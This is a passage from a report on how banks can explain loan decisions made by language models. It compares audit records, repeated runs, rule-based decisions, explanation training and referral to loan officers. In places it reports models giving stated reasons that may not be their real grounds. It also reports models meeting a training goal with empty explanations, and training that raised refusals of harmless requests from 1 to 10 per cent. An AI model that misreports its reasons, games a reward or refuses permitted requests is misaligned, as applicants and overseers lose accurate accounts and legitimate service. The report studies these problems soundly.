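| The record and its fingerprint | Nobody has altered the record | That its contents are true |
| The file, prompt, policy and model version | What information the model received | What the model would have done with a different file |
| Tests on changed files | How those changes affected the decision | The effect of changes nobody tested |
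| The model's stated reasons | What the model wrote | Why it refused the loan |

Ku and Siddiqui would therefore store the model's stated reasons as assertions, and count them as evidence of the grounds for the decision only if they passed separate tests. If the bank claims that an independent party has verified the record, the package should contain that party's signature, because a check by the bank's staff gives weaker assurance.

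Tests on changed files need many runs. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that if 30 runs in a row give the same decision, the model could still decide differently in up to about 11 per cent of runs. It takes 157 identical results to bring that limit below 2.4 per cent. By the same formula, the bank's 20 refusals out of 20 are compatible with an approval rate of up to 16 per cent. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not hold on a shared server. Before it sees any results, the bank should also decide what to change, how to analyse the results and how large a difference matters, so that it can't pick the test that suits it.

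Storing text costs little, but the tests could become expensive. Running the eight versions of the loan file 20 times each takes 160 runs for a single refusal. A bank might test every refusal that a model bases on a broad judgement and only a sample of the rest. It can't wait for complaints before testing, because a dispute may begin after the model is no longer available. The package is still a proposal, with no evidence yet of how well it would work in a real dispute.

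### Reporting the reasons that recur

A bank could also run the model many times before writing the letter and use the reasons that come up most often. In the loan example, this method picks the debt ratio, but repeating the exercise might give a different result. Suppose that, over the long run, the model cites the debts 45 per cent of the time, the credit history 35 per cent and another reason 20 per cent. In roughly a quarter of all sets of 20 runs, the credit history would come up more often than the debts. With 200 runs, this would still happen about 5 per cent of the time.

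A better method would be to ask the model for all the grounds in each run and count how often each one appears. Suppose the debts appear in 19 of 20 answers, the credit history in 18 and the income in 6. If the letter includes every ground that appears in at least half of the answers, it names the debts and the credit history. If these frequencies match the model's true rates, another 20 runs would give the same two reasons about 95 per cent of the time. The applicant would also learn about both problems at once.

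However, these counts still don't show which grounds affected the decision.

A medical study shows that agreement between a model's repeated answers can reveal little about its errors. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. For some models, they took the most common answer from repeated runs, usually 20, which changed the average results by less than one percentage point.

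They also measured how stable each answer was, on a scale where 100 means every run chose the same option. Without any reference text in the prompt, correct answers averaged 94.9, while wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient averaged 87.8. Even when they used three different models, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9 per cent of questions across the combinations they tried.

Wind and colleagues studied answers rather than reasons, but a reason's recurrence gives a bank no more cause to trust it. Repeated runs are most useful for measuring how much the reasons vary and listing grounds to test. The cost grows in proportion to the number of runs.

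### Asking for every reason

A much easier remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tried this in its recourse tests by also asking for every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. The share of explanations that gave recourse rose by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent. The leading commercial models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve.

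Asking for every rule worked less well when there were many reasons. Small open models gave recourse in 90 per cent of cases with two sufficient reasons but only 43 per cent with four or more. Switching on reasoning helped. Two models that had it on and were asked for every rule gave recourse in 84 and 90 per cent of cases with four or more reasons.

Asking the model to address the applicant, with no length limit, also helped most of the small models, but less than asking for every rule did. Most of that gain came from the extra length. In a test on three models, asking them to address the applicant while keeping the limit of two to four sentences made almost no difference.

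Asking a model for every reason makes its explanation longer and less precise. Explanations from the small models included an average of 4.6 facts, up from 3.3, and for ten of the eleven models a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the refusal. An applicant refused credit might then spend months correcting something that never counted against them.

The prompt also usually included the rules. Without them, the share for the strongest open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97 to 58 per cent. A bank whose language model makes the decisions may have no such rules to supply, so the longer list gives it only candidates, and it still has to test each one.

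### Letting written rules decide

The bank could avoid most of these problems by taking the decision away from the language model. The model would read the payslips, bank statements and letters, and fill in a form with facts such as monthly income, debts and length of credit history. An ordinary program would then apply the bank's lending rules to those facts.

For the applicant described earlier, who broke both the 40 per cent limit on debts and the two-year rule on credit history, the program lists both failures every time. It can also calculate which changes would lead to approval. The program is small enough to keep for decades, so the bank can rerun an old decision long after the language model is no longer available. The reasons it lists are the ones the bank actually applied, as European and American law require.

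A language model could still write the letter. When *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gave three models the complete list of reasons from the rule system, an average of 95 per cent of their explanations cited facts that could reverse the refusal. The share was 8 to 29 percentage points lower when the models received only the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The study concludes that organisations should build explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules that made them. A fixed template would be safer still, because it can't drop or add a reason.

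The main loss is flexibility, because a rule can't allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing it. An applicant may have only eight months of credit history because they have just moved from another country, where they repaid loans for ten years. A loan officer or a language model might accept that, but the applicant would fail the rule. Rules also treat an applicant with a ratio of 41 per cent very differently from one with 39 per cent. The bank would need a way to make exceptions, and whoever made them would have to give their own reasons.

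The language model can also misread the documents. If an applicant writes "I earn £3,000 a month in a good season", the model may enter £3,000 as their regular income. The program will then apply the right rule to the wrong figure. The result can still vary between runs if the model fills in the form differently each time, especially when the form asks for a judgement, such as whether the applicant's employment is "stable".

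Asking the model to quote its evidence catches only some of these errors. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) had a model assess invented job interview answers, each against three criteria. The model marked the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient and supported each mark with a quotation. Software checked that the quotation appeared in the answer, and fixed rules turned the three marks into a recommendation. In the final test, only 6 of 648 assessments failed the check. With the check, 8 recommendations disagreed with the reference answers, compared with 9 without it. Alsayed points out that finding a quotation in the answer doesn't prove that the model understood it.

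An error in the form is at least easier to challenge than an error inside a model. If the bank sends out the completed form, the applicant can check each figure against their own documents.

### Training the model to explain itself

A bank that wants to keep using the language model to make decisions could try training it to explain them better. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its explanations match its behaviour. They studied how it handled risky requests, such as requests for hate speech.

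The model first wrote a general rule about which requests of a certain kind it would refuse and which it would answer. It then responded to a request of that kind without seeing the rule. Language-model judges scored how well the response fitted the rule, and the training rewarded higher scores.

Training can make a model's explanations match its behaviour better by changing the explanations. In one test, a second model, Gemini, used the rules Llama gave after training to write requests that Llama ought to refuse. Llama refused 92 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent before training. The rules also became far more useful for predicting Llama's behaviour, scoring 81 per cent, up from −9 per cent, on the measure of gain that Mayne and colleagues used.

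Training can also change the behaviour to fit the explanations. Such training reduced the share of successful attacks on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The model's rules didn't become a better guide to its behaviour. The gain from reading them was −29 per cent, which means that an observer who read the rules predicted the model's responses less well than one who didn't.

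Pres and colleagues also found that models could satisfy the training goal with empty explanations. Without safeguards, the explanations often drifted towards the claim that the model followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. A bank's model might similarly learn to write that it had "considered all relevant factors". The researchers prevented such explanations with stricter prompts and additional rewards. They also needed examples of both refusals and answers, because a rule about refusing can't be properly tested on a model that almost never refuses.

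These explanations were general rules about a type of request. A bank would need to train on individual decisions, perhaps by rewarding explanations that correctly predict what the model does when one fact in the file changes. Pres and colleagues didn't test that. They also expect their method to miss rare behaviour, which could include an effect of postcode that appears in only a few files.

In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) present LEXMA, a method that makes a model write its reasoning, then an explanation and finally the decision. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B on US mortgage applications from 2024 and rewarded it when its decision matched the lender's. The reward applied to the whole text, so it favoured explanations that led to a matching decision. A second stage of training made the explanations for consumers more polite and easier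 to read. The whole process took about 38 hours on two graphics cards.

| System | Decisions matching the lender's |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with LEXMA | 85% |
| XGBoost, a conventional prediction method | 88% |

Lenders had approved about 75 per cent of the applications, so the untrained models did worse than approving everyone would have. The language models' figures are for the version that wrote to loan officers. Three mortgage professionals preferred the trained model's explanations in 24 of 30 comparisons, and consumers preferred them in 418 of 536.

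These preferences don't show that the explanations were faithful. The professionals also thought the trained model's decisions fitted the files much better, which may have made its explanations more convincing. Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy and readers' opinions, but didn't test whether changing a cited fact would change the decision.

Producing separate versions for different readers can also lead to conflicting decisions. Cheng and colleagues trained the tone separately so that the decisions would stay the same, and they describe the loss of accuracy as small. But their figures imply that the version for loan officers approved about 74 per cent of applications and the version for consumers about 87 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13 per cent of the files. A bank that used both could record a refusal and send the applicant a letter of approval. It would have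 to take the decision from one version and check that every letter matched that decision.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

If a model's output changes when it shouldn't, the bank can pass the case to a loan officer. This makes sense if instability is a sign of error, which Alsayed tested using invented interview answers, each in three wordings. If another AI assessment found that the three meant the same, the system kept its recommendations only when they agreed on whether to advance the candidate. Otherwise it withheld all three, and in practice a person would have to decide.

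In the final test, the system made recommendations on 195 of 216 answers before this stability check and 184 after it. Only one of the 11 withheld recommendations disagreed with the reference answer. The other ten came from five groups in which the system recommended "advance" for two wordings and made no recommendation for the third, although the reference answer was "advance" for all three. Since 8 of the 195 recommendations disagreed with the reference, 11 chosen at random would have included at least one of those 8 more than a third of the time.

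The check worked better in an earlier round. Of the 26 recommendations it withheld, 11 (42 per cent) had disagreed with the reference answers, compared with 14 per cent of all recommendations before the check. Instability may therefore be a useful warning in some sets of cases and almost useless in others. The reference answers came mostly from AI and no human independently checked them, so neither round shows how often the system was wrong about a candidate.

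The check also concerned only the recommendations. All 20 runs in the loan example end in refusal, so a similar check would not refer the case to anyone. The bank could add a second trigger, for example by sending a file to a loan officer when no leading reason appears in at least 60 per cent of runs. It would then refer many sound decisions too, because reasons can vary when several of them are true. The extra work could be considerable, since even Alsayed's simpler check raised the number of answers without a recommendation from 21 to 32.

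A referral also improves the explanation only if the officer assesses the file independently and records their own reasons.

### Which remedy repairs which fault

An organisation can combine these remedies. A bank, for example, might run its own copy of a model, store each decision, ask the model for every reason, and then test those reasons by changing the facts in the files. This last step is the most direct check for false reasons when a language model decides, and none of the other remedies replaces it.

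| Remedy | Variation between runs | Omission of true reasons | False reasons | Loss of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic serving | Repairs it for identical prompts | No | No | No |
| Keeping a copy of the model | No | No | No | Repairs it |
| Storing the decision and reasons | No | No | No | Preserves what the model wrote |
| Storing tests on changed files | Measures it | Finds some | Finds some | Preserves the tested answers |
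| Reporting recurring reasons | Reduces it | Helps | No | No |
| Asking for every reason | Not tested | Helps, less so with many reasons | May add some | No |
| Written rules decide | Leaves only variation in the extracted facts | Repairs it | Leaves extraction errors | Repairs it if the bank keeps the form and rules |
| Self-CTRL | Not tested | Not tested | Promising, but not tested on individual decisions | No |
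| LEXMA | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Referral to a person | Only if varying reasons trigger it | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Helps if the person records their own reasons |
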